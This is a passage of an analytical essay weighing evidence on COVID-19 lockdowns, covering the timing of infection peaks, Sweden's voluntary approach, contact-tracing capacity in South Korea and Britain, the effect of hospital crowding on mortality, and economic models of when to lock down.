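Some of the best evidence comes from phone data on Americans' visits to businesses. In *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion*, Goolsbee and Syverson (2020) compared similar businesses within the same commuting zone, a group of counties whose residents work and shop in one area. In spring 2020, one county in a zone could be under a stay-at-home order while its neighbour was not. People in both counties saw the same news and faced much the same outbreak, so a difference in how often they went out probably came from the order. The data covered visits to 2.25 million businesses between 1 March and 16 May, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Consumers' Fear of Virus Outweighs Lockdown's Impact on Business*. Goolsbee and Syverson collected county and city orders as well as state ones, because many of the hardest-hit counties acted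 before their states did.

Customer visits fell by 60 percentage points, and legal restrictions explain only 7 of those points, about 12% of the fall. Visits began to drop before the orders and were closely tied to the number of deaths in the county. Customers also moved from large, busy shops to quieter ones in the same trade, which suggests they feared infection. When states lifted their orders, visits rose only slightly, by about as much as the orders had reduced them. The orders had more effect on where people spent their money, moving customers from restaurants and bars to grocery shops.

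This design can only detect effects that stop at a county line. If an order in one county convinced people in the next county that the danger was real, the comparison counts their reaction as voluntary. The effect of all the orders together could therefore be larger than 7 points.

Even 7 points could have decided whether the epidemic grew or shrank. Suppose infections are proportional to visits and R starts at the Imperial modellers' 2.4. If visits fall by 53%, R drops to 1.13 and infections double about once a month. If they fall by 60%, R drops to 0.96 and infections slowly decline. But it is a guess that infections are proportional to visits. When half as many people go to a shop, each also meets half as many others there, so infections in shops could fall by three quarters. In that case voluntary distancing might have brought R below 1 without any order.

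Studies of other outcomes found that the law had a larger effect. Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of social distancing policy on labor market outcomes*, found that government policies explained about 60% of the 12-percentage-point fall in the American employment rate that spring. This is compatible with the result for shopping, because a restaurant with few customers may keep some of its staff for a while, but one that has to close usually can't. Irons and Raftery (2024) concluded that the American measures substantially reduced transmission. Irons adds that infections in the United States did not generally peak before restrictions began.

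### Working out when people caught the virus

Case counts can't show whether infections were already falling before a lockdown, because they lag infections and testing changed from week to week. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response*, Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) instead estimated past infections from deaths, because doctors missed far fewer deaths than infections and the criteria for counting deaths were fairly stable.

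The method needs to know how long fatal infections last. Using a dataset of 24,421 fatal cases and a separate estimate of the incubation period, Wood and colleagues describe the time from infection to death with a curve whose midpoint is about 23 days. About one in six of these people die within 15 days of infection, and about one in six take more than 37. The deaths on any one day therefore come from infections on many earlier days:

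expected deaths on day t = Σ I(t − d) × π(d)

Here I(t − d) is the number of people who caught a fatal infection d days earlier, π(d) is the probability that a fatal infection lasts d days, and the sum runs over all values of d. The deaths and the durations are known, so the researchers look for the infection curve that best reproduces the deaths, a method called deconvolution. Many jagged curves would fit almost equally well, so they favor smooth ones.

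A simpler approach is to move each death back by a randomly chosen delay, and Wood and colleagues say at least one group advising British policymakers did this. It gives the wrong answer because early in an epidemic, most of the people who have died are those who died quickly. To check their own curves, the researchers simulated the deaths each curve would produce, and the simulated deaths matched the recorded ones.

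The REACT-2 survey provides an independent check for England. It tested a random sample of people for antibodies and asked those who had them when their symptoms began. Their answers put the peak slightly earlier than estimates based on deaths do. People don't always remember such dates well, but the survey doesn't depend on any assumption about how long fatal infections last.

Wood and colleagues applied the method to the period from early 2020 to early 2021 in England, Scotland, Belgium, Denmark, Italy, the Netherlands, Portugal, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland. Infections began to fall at the time of the lockdown in only two waves, Belgium's first and Italy's second. In the other waves, they peaked before the lockdown or began to fall without one.

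Their estimates of R are less conclusive. R had fallen sharply before every lockdown, but it was typically around 1 when the lockdown began. It was clearly below 1 before the first lockdown only in England, Italy and the Netherlands. Infections are roughly level when R is close to 1, so an error of a few days could change whether the peak appears to come before or after a lockdown.

### Why infections fall after a lockdown

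In country after country, cases rose, the government imposed a lockdown, and cases fell. Wood and colleagues argue that this pattern, which many people take as proof that lockdowns worked, would appear even if lockdowns were unnecessary. Governments don't impose lockdowns while cases are falling, and they usually try everything else first. Infections have to fall eventually, so the fall will always follow the last and strictest measure. Cases and deaths also lag infections by a week or more, so they can still be rising when earlier measures have already succeeded.

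This is a good argument against treating the pattern as proof, but it doesn't show that lockdowns were unnecessary, because growth could have continued for a long time without them. If nobody had reduced their contacts, immunity would have stopped growth only after about 58% of people had caught the virus.

Wood and colleagues think immunity can slow an epidemic sooner than this, because the most sociable and most susceptible people tend to catch the virus first. In their version of the compartment model, new infections are proportional to S^λ, where S is the fraction of people still susceptible. If everyone is identical, λ is 1. They cite one estimate of 2.9 for England and Scotland, and they calculate that the variation in the models that advised the UK government corresponds to a λ of about 1.2. New infections stop growing when R0 × S^λ = 1. With an R0 of 2.4 and a λ of 2.9, they stop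 growing once 26% of people have caught the virus.

Even that is far more than the 5% or so in Spain's antibody survey. With a λ of 2.9, immunity in 5% of people lowers R by only 14%, but R had to fall by 58%. Immunity alone could explain the fall only if the survey missed about four in five past infections. It is much more likely that infections fell mainly because people had fewer contacts, whether they chose to or had to.

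### Flaxman's result and the argument over it

Flaxman and colleagues (2020), a team at Imperial College London, reached the opposite conclusion in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*. They fitted a model to deaths in 11 countries and found that measures had brought R below 1, with lockdowns having by far the largest effect. They estimated that all the measures together had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by early May. This estimate assumes that without government measures, people would not have changed their behaviour even as millions died.

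In the model, R can change only on the dates of government measures, so the model attributes the effect of voluntary distancing to whichever measures came closest in time. Each measure has the same proportional effect in every country, except lockdown, whose effect can vary between countries. Sweden never locked down, so the model treats the last measure it took as a lockdown.

Wood and colleagues object most strongly to the assumption that R stayed constant during a lockdown. R is an average over infected people. When a lockdown begins, most of them are confined at home, where they infect their households and then run out of people to infect. Hospital staff and other key workers keep meeting people, so they make up a growing share of the infected. Average R should therefore dip and then partly recover. A model that can't reproduce this may fit the deaths by overestimating growth before the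 lockdown. When Wood replaced the fixed steps in R with a smooth curve, estimated infections in England peaked before the lockdown. Wood and colleagues also object that Flaxman's team counted deaths on the day officials reported them, not the day they happened.

Wood and colleagues make a similar criticism of the Imperial model by Knock and colleagues, which produced the estimate of 23,000 avoidable deaths. They rebuilt it with a more flexible R and corrected several rates that they thought didn't match the cited sources. In the rebuilt model, infections again peaked before the lockdown. They also criticise a Cambridge model for keeping transmission constant until the lockdown, which made it almost certain to show infections rising until then.

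In a published reply, the Cambridge modellers reran their model with transmission free to change before the lockdown. R fell earlier than in the original version, but for England as a whole it stayed above 1 until the lockdown, even when they used Wood's figures for the time from infection to death. London was the exception, with R below 1 before the lockdown.

They then tested Wood's method on a simulated epidemic in which transmission dropped suddenly on the day of the lockdown. When they used the method to reconstruct infections from the simulated deaths, it put the peak four to five days too early because it smooths out abrupt changes. The UK's advisory measures came only seven days before its lockdown, so an error of this size could easily lead researchers to credit the advice with a fall in infections that the lockdown caused. Wood had made similar checks in earlier papers and concluded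 that his timing was sound.

Infections in London probably peaked before the lockdown, since both sides find that they did. London had a large share of England's early infections, so a national curve can show a peak that most regions had not reached. The timing elsewhere is less clear. The REACT-2 survey supports Wood, but the simulation is a good reason not to treat his dates as accurate to within a few days.

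### A lockdown after the peak

A lockdown can still save many lives if infections are already falling. If R is 0.9 and the generation interval is 5.2 days, infections halve about every 34 days. If a lockdown lowers R to 0.7, they halve every 10 days, and about 70% fewer people catch the virus during the rest of the wave. Wood and colleagues accept that lockdowns probably made waves subside faster, but claim that most of them were not needed to make infections start falling.

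The Cambridge modellers estimate that the lockdown prevented about 2,700 deaths in London, even though infections there were already falling, and 178,000 in England as a whole (interval 124,000 to 236,000). These estimates assume that without the lockdown, transmission and contacts would have stayed at their levels just before it. People would surely have become more careful if deaths had kept rising, so the estimate for England is probably too high. The London estimate depends less on this assumption, because people had less reason to become more afraid while infections were falling.

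Intensive care doctors made a more practical objection to Wood's paper. Hospitals were under so much pressure that patient numbers had to fall quickly, and a slow decline from a high peak would have kept hospitals full for weeks.

### Sweden

Sweden is the closest we have to a test of what happens without a lockdown. It had a large first wave and never ordered people to stay at home, but it did impose some restrictions. It banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March 2020 and of more than 50 on 29 March, and it banned visits to care homes from 1 April. Upper secondary schools and universities moved to distance learning, and restaurants could serve only seated customers. Shops, gyms and schools for children under 16 stayed open. The Public Health Agency asked people to work from home if they could, to stay at home with even mild symptoms and, if they were over 70, to avoid close contact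 with others.

Many Swedes changed their behaviour. Andersen and colleagues (2020) compared bank transactions in Sweden with those in Denmark, which closed its schools and many businesses in mid-March. Spending fell by about 25% in Sweden and 29% in Denmark, a small difference, as it was between American counties. Spending is only a rough guide to contact, since people can spend an evening with friends or a day at school without buying anything.

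Infections in Sweden's first wave fell without a lockdown. Imperial modellers had forecast about 35,000 first-wave deaths if the whole population kept apart without a full lockdown, the scenario that Wood and colleagues consider closest to Swedish policy. Fewer than 6,000 people died. Sweden is only one country, and the comparison depends on whether Wood and colleagues chose the right scenario. But a forecast about six times the actual toll suggests that the modellers underestimated how much people would change their behaviour without an order.

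By the end of June 2020 Sweden had reported a little over 500 COVID-19 deaths per million people, about five times the rate in Denmark and about ten times the rate in Norway, but lower than in the UK, Spain or Italy. Sweden's defenders usually compare it with the rest of Europe, while its critics compare it with the other Nordic countries. The Nordic comparison is fairer for the first wave, because these countries are more alike in population density, household size and trust in government. But Sweden probably had more infections than its neighbours by early March, partly because many Stockholm residents had just returned from skiing holidays in the Alps.

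Timing could explain much of the gap. If infections were doubling every three days and Swedes cut their contacts as much as Danes did, but a week later in the outbreak, Sweden would have had about five times as many deaths. A ten-day delay would have meant about ten times as many. Denmark's rules were also stricter, so this doesn't prove that timing was the cause.

Sweden did much better over the pandemic as a whole. Its excess mortality from 2020 to 2022 was among the lowest in Europe, and some estimates put it no higher than in the other Nordic countries. A larger share of its neighbours' deaths came later, after they had vaccinated most people and lifted their restrictions. Sweden still had more confirmed COVID-19 deaths per person than they did.

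Rankings by excess mortality need some caution because they depend on estimates of how many people would have died without the pandemic. Wood and colleagues put UK excess deaths for 2020 to 2022 at about 95,000, while official estimates are over 160,000. Much of this difference comes from the choice of baseline years and assumptions about whether life expectancy would have kept improving. Such choices could easily change the order of countries whose excess mortality is as close as that of Sweden, Denmark and Norway.

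Sweden's Corona Commission concluded in 2022 that relying mainly on advice and voluntary action was fundamentally right, but that the country should have taken stronger measures in February and March 2020. That seems a fair reading of the evidence. Sweden is a strong counterexample to the claim that only a lockdown can reverse a wave, but its first-wave deaths do not support delaying a response.

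### Fear also came late

A stay-at-home order adds little if fear already keeps people at home. But people tend to become afraid only once an outbreak is large. In Goolsbee and Syverson's data, visits to businesses were closely tied to deaths in the county, which lag infections by about three weeks. A public that waited for local deaths would therefore react even later than a government that waited for hospital admissions.

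News from abroad helped people react sooner, and both Spaniards and Americans began staying home before they were ordered to. But people across much of Europe and North America became alarmed within the same few weeks of March, whatever stage their local outbreak had reached. This helped London, where the outbreak was further along, much less than places where the virus had arrived late.

This limits what we can learn from the American comparison about acting early. The orders in the study came when people were already frightened, which is when an order is likely to add least. In late February few Americans had changed their habits, so an order then might have reduced visits by far more than 7 points, or many people might have refused to follow it. No American county issued an order that early, so we can't know from the data which would have happened.

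Fear also fades as deaths fall, so people guided by it may relax too soon. Wood and colleagues find that waves in Sweden, and in Switzerland when it did not lock down, were broader and had several smaller peaks. People becoming careful when deaths rose and relaxing when deaths fell could produce this pattern, but so could changes in official rules.

### What earlier warnings could have done

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry left open whether earlier advisory measures would have shortened the lockdown or made it unnecessary. The answer depends on whether advice alone could have brought R below 1.

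On Arnold's estimates, if the advice of 16 March had come on 9 March and worked equally well, the outbreak would have been 3.8 times smaller when the advice took effect, but infections would have kept growing at 6% a day and reached their 23 March level on about 8 April. The government would have gained 16 days to expand testing and protect care homes, but it would still have needed a lockdown or some other way to stop the growth. If Wood is right that infections were already falling before the lockdown, the same advice a week earlier would have ended a much smaller wave, and the UK might have avoided a lockdown altogether.

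Both versions assume that people would have listened on 9 March, when the UK had recorded only a handful of deaths. There is reason to doubt this, because on 22 March, the day before the lockdown, SPI-B said that a substantial number of people "still do not feel sufficiently personally threatened". It recommended increasing their sense of threat with "hard hitting emotional messaging". Wood and colleagues object that this distorted the risk to young people, which was low. The government could have told young people honestly that they were unlikely to become seriously ill, but that their precautions would protect people who might die.

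The government also couldn't warn people about an outbreak it hadn't measured. The UK didn't take its first random samples of the population until 25 April. Wood and colleagues argue that it could have started much sooner. Laboratories could process about 1,500 tests a day on 11 March and over 6,000 by 20 March, and a good survey would have needed only a fraction of these because they can combine many samples in one test.

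Such a survey would have found very few infections at first, but even a few would have been informative. SAGE's upper estimate on 10 March was that 10,000 people in the UK were infected. At that level, a random sample of 5,000 people would be expected to include fewer than one infected person. If one person in a thousand was infected, it would include about five. Five positives, confirmed by repeat tests, would have suggested that the outbreak was several times larger than ministers thought, and given them concrete evidence to present to the public before hospitals began to fill.

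## Contact tracing and hospital beds: South Korea, Britain and Lombardy

A lockdown works roughly as well on 10,000 infections as on 1,000, so a week's delay multiplies the total by a predictable factor. Contact tracing becomes less effective as cases increase, because each one takes up a trained person's time. A health department that could stop a small outbreak may fail completely against one only twice as large. Hospitals also have limited beds and nurses, and patients may be more likely to die when these run short. A delay can therefore do more harm than the growth in infections alone would suggest.

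### Finding contacts in time

Tracers ask each person who tests positive whom they have met, then ask those contacts to stay at home before they can infect anyone else. Suppose each infected person infects 2.5 others, tracers find 80% of these, and quarantine prevents 80% of the infections they would have caused. Tracing then prevents 64% of the next round of infections, lowering R from 2.5 to 0.9. If tracers reach the same contacts late, when quarantine can prevent only half of their infections, R is 1.5 and the outbreak keeps growing. To bring R below 1, the share of infected contacts found multiplied by the share of their infections prevented must exceed 60%, so each share must itself exceed 60%.

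Tracers also have to know about the first person in the chain. If tests find only half of infected people, the same tracing that brought R down to 0.9 leaves it at 1.7.

*Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a systematic review of 32 studies, concludes that health workers have two to three days after someone develops symptoms to isolate that person and quarantine at least 80% of their contacts. Modelling studies consistently found that prompt, thorough tracing could stop the virus, for example by cutting R from 2.2 to 0.57. The review rates the evidence from real outbreaks as very low certainty. Hong Kong traced contacts and recorded only 1,084 cases and four deaths in its first four and a half months, but its people also wore masks and kept apart, so it is hard to say how much tracing contributed.

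In February 2020 Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues published an influential model in *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts*. According to the review *Global strategies and effectiveness for COVID-19 prevention through contact tracing, screening, quarantine*, their simulated outbreaks began with 5, 20 or 40 imported cases. At an R0 of 1.5, tracers could control most outbreaks by finding fewer than half of all contacts. They had to find more than 70% at an R0 of 2.5 and more than 90% at 3.5.

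Contact tracing was less likely to control outbreaks that started with more cases. With 40 starting cases and an R0 of 2.5 or more, it had a realistic chance only if less than 1% of transmission happened before symptoms. Later estimates put the actual share at a third or more.

The number of starting cases affects whether an outbreak dies out by chance. Most people infected with the coronavirus pass it on to nobody, while a few infect many others, so most chains of infection die out if tracing keeps R close to 1. Suppose the chain started by each imported case has a 98% chance of dying out. With five cases, the chance that all the chains die out is 0.98⁵, or 90%. It falls to 67% with 20 cases and 45% with 40. An outbreak that doubles every three days grows from 5 cases to 40 in nine days.

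### More cases than tracers can handle

In Hellewell's model, tracers find the same share of contacts however many cases there are. Contreras, Dehning and colleagues (2021) limited tracing capacity in *The challenges of containing SARS-CoV-2 via test-trace-and-isolate*. Their model, which uses German figures where possible, divides infected people into a hidden pool, who behave like everyone else, and a traced pool, who isolate. Tracers find 66% of contacts without delay until the number of new cases found each day reaches a cap.

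The researchers began with an epidemic that tracing kept stable, although people in the hidden pool would infect 1.8 others each. They then added 4,000 infections, most of them within a week, to represent Germans coming home from summer holidays. The epidemic slowly became stable again if tracers could handle 718 cases a day, but grew out of control if they could handle only 470. Once cases exceeded the limit, tracers missed more contacts, who stayed in the hidden pool and infected more people, which pushed cases further above the limit.

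Control can also fail without a sudden shock. In another simulation, people relax a little and the hidden reproduction number rises from 1.8 to 2.0. Cases grow slowly for about 100 days, then rise sharply when they reach the cap, even though nobody's behaviour has changed since the first day. An official watching the case count during those 100 days would see a mild problem and might decide there was plenty of time.

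In practice, tracing would fail gradually as tracers fell behind, rather than at one exact threshold. Contreras and colleagues expect tracing to become useless once delays exceed the generation interval, which they put at four days. *A mathematical model to assess the effectiveness of test-trace-isolate-and-quarantine under limited capacities*, which includes tracing delays and people who don't fully isolate, also finds that tracing becomes less effective as an outbreak grows.

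A small example shows how this changes the harm from a delay. *Efficacy of contact tracing for the containment of the 2019 novel coronavirus* (Keeling, Hollingsworth and Read, 2020) used a survey of over 5,800 people's social contacts to estimate that British tracers would have to follow up about 36 people per case. Suppose a region has 100 tracers, and each can handle one case and its 36 contacts in each five-day generation interval. Suppose also that traced cases infect 0.8 people on average and untraced cases infect 2.

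With 120 new cases, the tracers handle 100, who infect 80 people. The other 20 infect 40, so the next generation has 120 cases again. This is the tipping point. Without any tracing, cases double every five days, so each row of this table represents a start five days later than the row above:

| New cases when tracing starts | 5 days later | 10 days | 15 days | 20 days | 25 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
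| 40 | 32 | 26 | 20 | 16 | 13 |
| 80 | 64 | 51 | 41 | 33 | 26 |
| 160 | 200 | 280 | 440 | 760 | 1,400 |

Starting the outbreak at 80 cases instead of 40 doubles the eventual total from 200 to 400, as the simple formula predicts. If it starts at 160, tracing never gets it under control. In the last row, R rises from 1.25 in the first generation to 1.84 in the fifth because the tracers handle a shrinking share of cases.

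Hiring another 100 tracers would raise the tipping point to 240 cases, which gives the region just five more days. Regaining control takes much longer. If a lockdown halves infections every two weeks, cases take seven weeks to fall from 1,400 to below 120.

### South Korea after MERS

In 2015 one traveller brought MERS, a related and much deadlier coronavirus, to South Korea. It spread through crowded hospitals, infected 186 people and killed 38. The government then changed the law so that it could approve tests quickly in an emergency and trace contacts with phone locations, card payments and security cameras. It also hired more epidemic investigators. In late January 2020 officials asked companies to develop COVID-19 tests and approved the first on 4 February, when the country had confirmed 16 cases.

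On 18 February doctors diagnosed COVID-19 in a member of the Shincheonji church in Daegu, a city of about 2.4 million people. She had been to crowded services while ill. South Korea had confirmed 30 cases before hers, but the total passed 600 on 23 February and 3,000 by the end of the month. Officials obtained a list of more than 200,000 church members, contacted them to ask about symptoms and concentrated testing on those in Daegu. By mid-March, the country's laboratories could run at least 15,000 tests a day and over 250,000 people had been tested.

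New cases in South Korea peaked at about 900 a day on 29 February and fell to around 100 by mid-March, without a legally binding stay-at-home order. By the end of April, the country had recorded about 250 deaths, compared with more than 26,000 in the UK.

The response still nearly failed in Daegu. In early March more than 2,000 people with confirmed infections were waiting at home for a hospital bed, and some died there. The government then moved patients with mild illness into dormitories and training centres where staff could monitor them, which freed hospital beds for the seriously ill.

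### Britain runs out of capacity

SAGE met on the day of the Daegu diagnosis. According to its minutes, Public Health England could cope with five new cases a week, which meant isolating about 800 contacts, and might be able to expand to 50 cases a week. With infections doubling every three days, that tenfold expansion would have kept up with new cases for only ten extra days.

By 12 March, when the UK stopped testing and tracing in the community, it had confirmed about 590 cases, more than 100 of them that day. It was finding more cases in a day than its tracers could handle in a week, and it was missing most infections. It was running 1,500 tests a day, roughly a tenth of South Korea's capacity, though its population was larger.

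The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report* (2026) examines the UK's test and trace programme. LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds* reports that Heather Hallett, the inquiry's chair, attributes the decision to stop contact tracing to a lack of tests, equipment and laboratory capacity. She says that early efforts at containment "were doomed to fail" because the system could handle only a relatively small number of cases. When ministers began to expand the system, they didn't know what private and public laboratories could do, and they failed to work with local authorities that had experience of tracing.

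That makes the decision of 12 March easier to defend, because a few overworked tracers could have done little against thousands of infections. The harmful delay came earlier, when cases were still rare and the government could have expanded capacity. The UK's plans for influenza probably made this seem less urgent, although *What further should be done to control COVID-19 outbreaks* (He, 2020) notes that isolation and tracing had worked against smallpox and SARS.

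Stopping still did harm, because restarting tracing after the lockdown meant building much of the system from scratch.

### How far the comparison goes

South Korea had confirmed about 600 cases by 23 February, and the UK had confirmed about as many by 12 March. Many of South Korea's infections were in one church in one city, and officials had its membership list. In the UK, however, most infected people had no connection to a known case.

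The British outbreak also had many more starting points. According to LBC's account of the inquiry's report, about 6.8 million people arrived in the UK by air in February 2020 and another 3.8 million in March, while South Korea was among the countries that introduced border controls early. Using genetic analysis, du Plessis, McCrone and colleagues (2021) found that travellers had started more than 1,000 separate chains of transmission in the UK. Even if each chain had a 98% chance of dying out, the chance of them all dying out would be practically zero.

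South Koreans also wore masks and went out less, especially in Daegu, and the government used surveillance powers that many British people would have opposed. In Contreras's model, testing and tracing can control an outbreak only up to a reproduction number of about 1.9 (interval 1.42 to 2.70). R0 is about 3.3, so people would still have to cut their contacts by roughly 25% to 55%.

Even with Korean levels of testing, the UK would therefore probably have needed some restrictions. Germany also closed schools and restricted gatherings in March, although the inquiry counts it among the countries that were better prepared and had a much lower death rate in the first six months. But South Korea shows that a prepared country can keep tracing contacts when it has several thousand confirmed cases, whereas the UK had to stop at around 600.

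### Intensive care in Lombardy

Before the pandemic, Lombardy had about 720 intensive care beds, and in winter 85% to 90% of them were usually occupied. On 3 April 2020 nearly 1,400 COVID-19 patients were in intensive care there. Hospitals made room by converting operating theatres and other wards. On 6 March the Italian society of anaesthetists and intensive care doctors published guidance saying that doctors might have to set an age limit for intensive care and give priority to patients with the best chance of survival.

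Planning was difficult because small differences in assumptions led to enormous differences in the forecast. In a paper of 13 March, Grasselli, Pesenti and Cecconi, who helped to coordinate Lombardy's intensive care, projected 869 intensive care admissions by 20 March if growth was linear and 14,542 if it was exponential. Lombardy had admitted about 1,600 patients by 18 March. Hospitals could not have prepared for the exponential projection, and they would have run out of beds if they had prepared for the linear one.

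Soria, Galimberti and colleagues (2021), in *The high volume of patients admitted during the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic*, compared patients' risk of death at a large hospital in northern Italy on days with different numbers of admissions and patients. Patients were more likely to die when the hospital was fuller. They adjusted only for age and sex, so some of the difference could be because people arrived more seriously ill on the busiest days.

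### Death rates in crowded hospitals

The best-known estimate of the harm comes from *Association Between Caseload Surge and COVID-19 Survival in 558 U.S. Hospitals*, by Kadri, Sun and colleagues (2021). They studied 144,116 COVID-19 patients admitted between March and August 2020. For each hospital and month, they compared the number of COVID-19 patients, weighted by how ill they were, with the hospital's normal number of beds. They then ranked these hospital-months by crowding and compared the odds of death in the more crowded ones with those in the less crowded half, adjusting for differences between patients.

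The last column converts their odds ratios into risks, supposing that 15% of patients die in the less crowded half:

| How crowded the hospital was that month | Adjusted odds ratio | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Less crowded half | 1.00 | 15% |
| 50th to 75th percentile | 1.11 | 16% |
| 75th to 90th percentile | 1.24 | 18% |
| 90th to 95th percentile | 1.42 | 20% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | 1.59 | 22% |
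| Top 1% | 2.00 | 26% |

The study attributes 5,868 deaths, nearly one in four, to crowding, assuming crowding caused the difference in survival. RT Magazine's *Hospitalization surges tied to 1 in 4 COVID-19 deaths* notes that the relationship was stronger in June to August than in March to May, although doctors were using corticosteroids more by then, so better treatment evidently didn't protect patients from the effects of crowding. ACP Hospitalist's *One in five COVID-19 deaths during delta wave may have resulted* (2024) describes a similar analysis of 223,380 patients at 620 American hospitals in the second half of 2021. Crowding was associated with higher mortality in every type of hospital, from small ones to those with the most advanced life support.

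In the Kadri study, risk rises gradually and is already higher in moderately crowded hospitals. Bravata, Perkins and colleagues (2021) found a pattern that looks more like a threshold in *Association of Intensive Care Unit Patient Load and Demand With Mortality Rates*, a study of American veterans' hospitals. They compared the number of COVID-19 patients in intensive care with the highest number each hospital had treated at one time. Mortality barely changed below half of that peak. Above three quarters of it, intensive care patients died at nearly twice the rate they did when numbers were below a quarter. Hospitals may cope by stretching their staff until they can't stretch them any further.

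Wilde and colleagues (2021) found that intensive care patients in England had 23% higher odds of death if they were admitted when more than 85% of beds with ventilators were occupied than if 45% to 85% were. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*, from March 2026, says that healthcare systems "came close to collapse" and that some seriously ill people did not get into intensive care. It doesn't estimate how many deaths this caused. Millions of patients with other illnesses had non-urgent operations cancelled, and some waited so long for diagnosis or treatment that their conditions became untreatable.

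Staffing limited intensive care as much as beds did. An intensive care nurse in the UK normally looks after one patient on a ventilator, but the chair's statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 3 Report* says that from the end of March 2020 one nurse could have up to four. The government quickly built a temporary hospital in London with room for thousands of beds, but it treated only 54 patients in the first wave, partly because it had too few intensive care nurses.

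### Sicker patients or worse care?

When a hospital is nearly full, doctors may send home people they would normally admit, and others stay away until they are very ill. Admitted patients are then sicker on average, so a larger share would die even with the usual care. Researchers can adjust for age and existing illnesses, but medical records give only a rough measure of how ill each patient is.

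*Seasonal COVID-19 surge related hospital volumes and case fatality rates* found signs of this among more than 7,000 patients. Their adjusted risk of death rose as cases surged in the winter of 2020–21 and fell in the spring. But patients seemed more seriously ill at their first visit during the surge, perhaps because they had waited longer to seek care.

*Outcomes Among Patients Hospitalized With Non–COVID-19 Conditions*, a Canadian study, found that COVID-19 patients in Ontario and Alberta were more likely to die when hospitals were crowded with other COVID-19 patients (adjusted odds ratio 1.80), but patients with any of five other conditions were not. If crowding had made care worse throughout the hospital, those patients should have died more often too. How sick the COVID-19 patients were may explain much of the effect. Hospitals may also have protected their other patients by cancelling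 operations, while the strain fell on COVID-19 wards and intensive care.

Treatment also changed quickly. In *Surge effects and survival to hospital discharge in critical care patients*, a study of 26 hospitals in the western United States, survival among intensive care patients rose from 60.0% in the first two weeks to 67.6% in the last two, over less than three months. Where crowding eased over the spring, anyone who simply compared a crowded month with a quiet one would attribute lives saved by better treatment to the extra space.

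Some errors instead understate the effect of crowding. Studies of hospital patients leave out people who died at home because an ambulance came too late, and studies of intensive care leave out people who never got a bed. Crowding probably caused deaths, but Kadri's estimate of one in four is too uncertain to treat as a measured effect.

Even if that figure is right, crowding adds much less to the harm from a delay than the growth in infections does. At England's growth rate, a week's delay multiplies infections by 3.8. If crowding causes 23% of deaths in the larger outbreak and none in the smaller one, the delay multiplies deaths by 4.9, and acting a week earlier averts 80% of deaths, compared with 74% without crowding.

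A complete collapse would have been worse. About half of Lombardy's intensive care patients died, so without any intensive care, deaths among these patients could roughly have doubled. Running out of oxygen on ordinary wards could have killed many more, because far more patients depended on oxygen than on intensive care.

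## Economic models of when to lock down and how hard

The estimates of the effect of a week's delay in England and the United States cover infections and deaths but not the economic cost of the lockdown itself. In March 2020 economists began to include that cost. They combined a compartment model of the epidemic with a simple model of the economy and asked which restrictions, on which dates, would do the least total harm. In some of their models the best policy is to act at once, while in others it is to wait until several per cent of the population is infected.

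### A planner who puts a price on each life

Alvarez, Argente and Lippi (2020), in *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lockdown*, imagine a planner who decides what share of people, L(t), to keep at home on each day t. The planner minimises

∫ e^(−(δ + ν)t) × { w L(t) [S(t) + I(t)] + v D(t) } dt

The first term in the curly brackets is the output lost to lockdown on day t. S(t) and I(t) are the shares of the population who are susceptible and infected, and w is what one person produces. People at home produce nothing, but those who have recovered keep working because the model assumes a test can identify them. The second term is the number of deaths that day, D(t), multiplied by v, the value of a life. The factor in front gives less weight to later costs. It combines an interest rate, δ, of 5% a year with ν, the rate at which a vaccine and a cure might arrive and end the problem. Alvarez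 and colleagues assume they arrive after a year and a half on average.

In the model, 1% of infected people die when infections are rare, rising to 3% when 40% of the population is infected at once and hospitals are full. A life is valued at 20 times annual GDP per person, or $1.3 million. This is far below the roughly $10 million typical in American research, because most people who died of COVID-19 were old and had fewer years left to live.

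With these settings, the best lockdown begins after two weeks, covers 60% of the population at its peak and ends after about four months. It costs 8% of a year's GDP. In the published version, *A Simple Planning Problem for COVID-19 Lock-down, Testing, and Tracing* (Alvarez, Argente and Lippi, 2021), almost 50% of the population is in lockdown after a month, and the lockdown lasts just under four months in total.

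The two weeks are counted from when 1% of the population is already infected, so the lockdown starts later in the outbreak than it sounds. Running the model's equations forward for two weeks gives 6% to 7% infected at that point and about 10% who have ever caught the virus. Spain's antibody survey put the share ever infected at 5% at the end of April 2020, when its first wave was almost over, so the planner locks down at a later stage of the outbreak than Spain had reached by then.

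The planner has little reason to hurry because suppression is impossible in the model. R0 is 3.6, and the strictest lockdown allowed keeps 70% of people at home but is only half effective, so it removes 35% of susceptible people and 35% of infected people from circulation. Contacts between the two groups fall to 0.65², or 42%, of normal, which lowers R only to 1.5. Alvarez and colleagues say they have no hard evidence for assuming that lockdown is half effective. In England, R fell to 0.68 during the first lockdown, according to the Imperial estimate.

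If the fatality rate stays at 1% however full the hospitals are, the best policy in this model is essentially no lockdown. Without restrictions, 97% of people eventually catch the virus. If no vaccine arrives, herd immunity requires 72% to have been infected, so even a perfectly managed epidemic spares only another 25% of the population. That would prevent deaths equal to 0.25% of the population. The planner values those lives at 5% of a year's GDP, which is less than the benchmark lockdown costs.

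The value assigned to a life matters just as much. Halving it shortens the lockdown to about 50 days, while raising it to 30 times annual GDP per person lengthens the lockdown to just over six months. At 140 times, close to the usual American figure, the lockdown starts almost immediately and stays at its maximum for about ten months. A reader could therefore accept all the model's epidemiological assumptions and still reject its start date.

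### When people already protect themselves

Alvarez's model has no voluntary distancing, so anyone the planner doesn't lock down carries on as normal. In *The Macroeconomics of Epidemics*, Eichenbaum, Rebelo and Trabandt (2020) let people choose how much to shop and work, and each activity accounts for a sixth of transmission at the start. Susceptible people cut back to avoid infection, but infected people have no selfish reason to, and they ignore the risk they pose to others. The government corrects this externality with a tax on consumption, which represents closures and other restrictions, and returns the revenue to people in equal shares.

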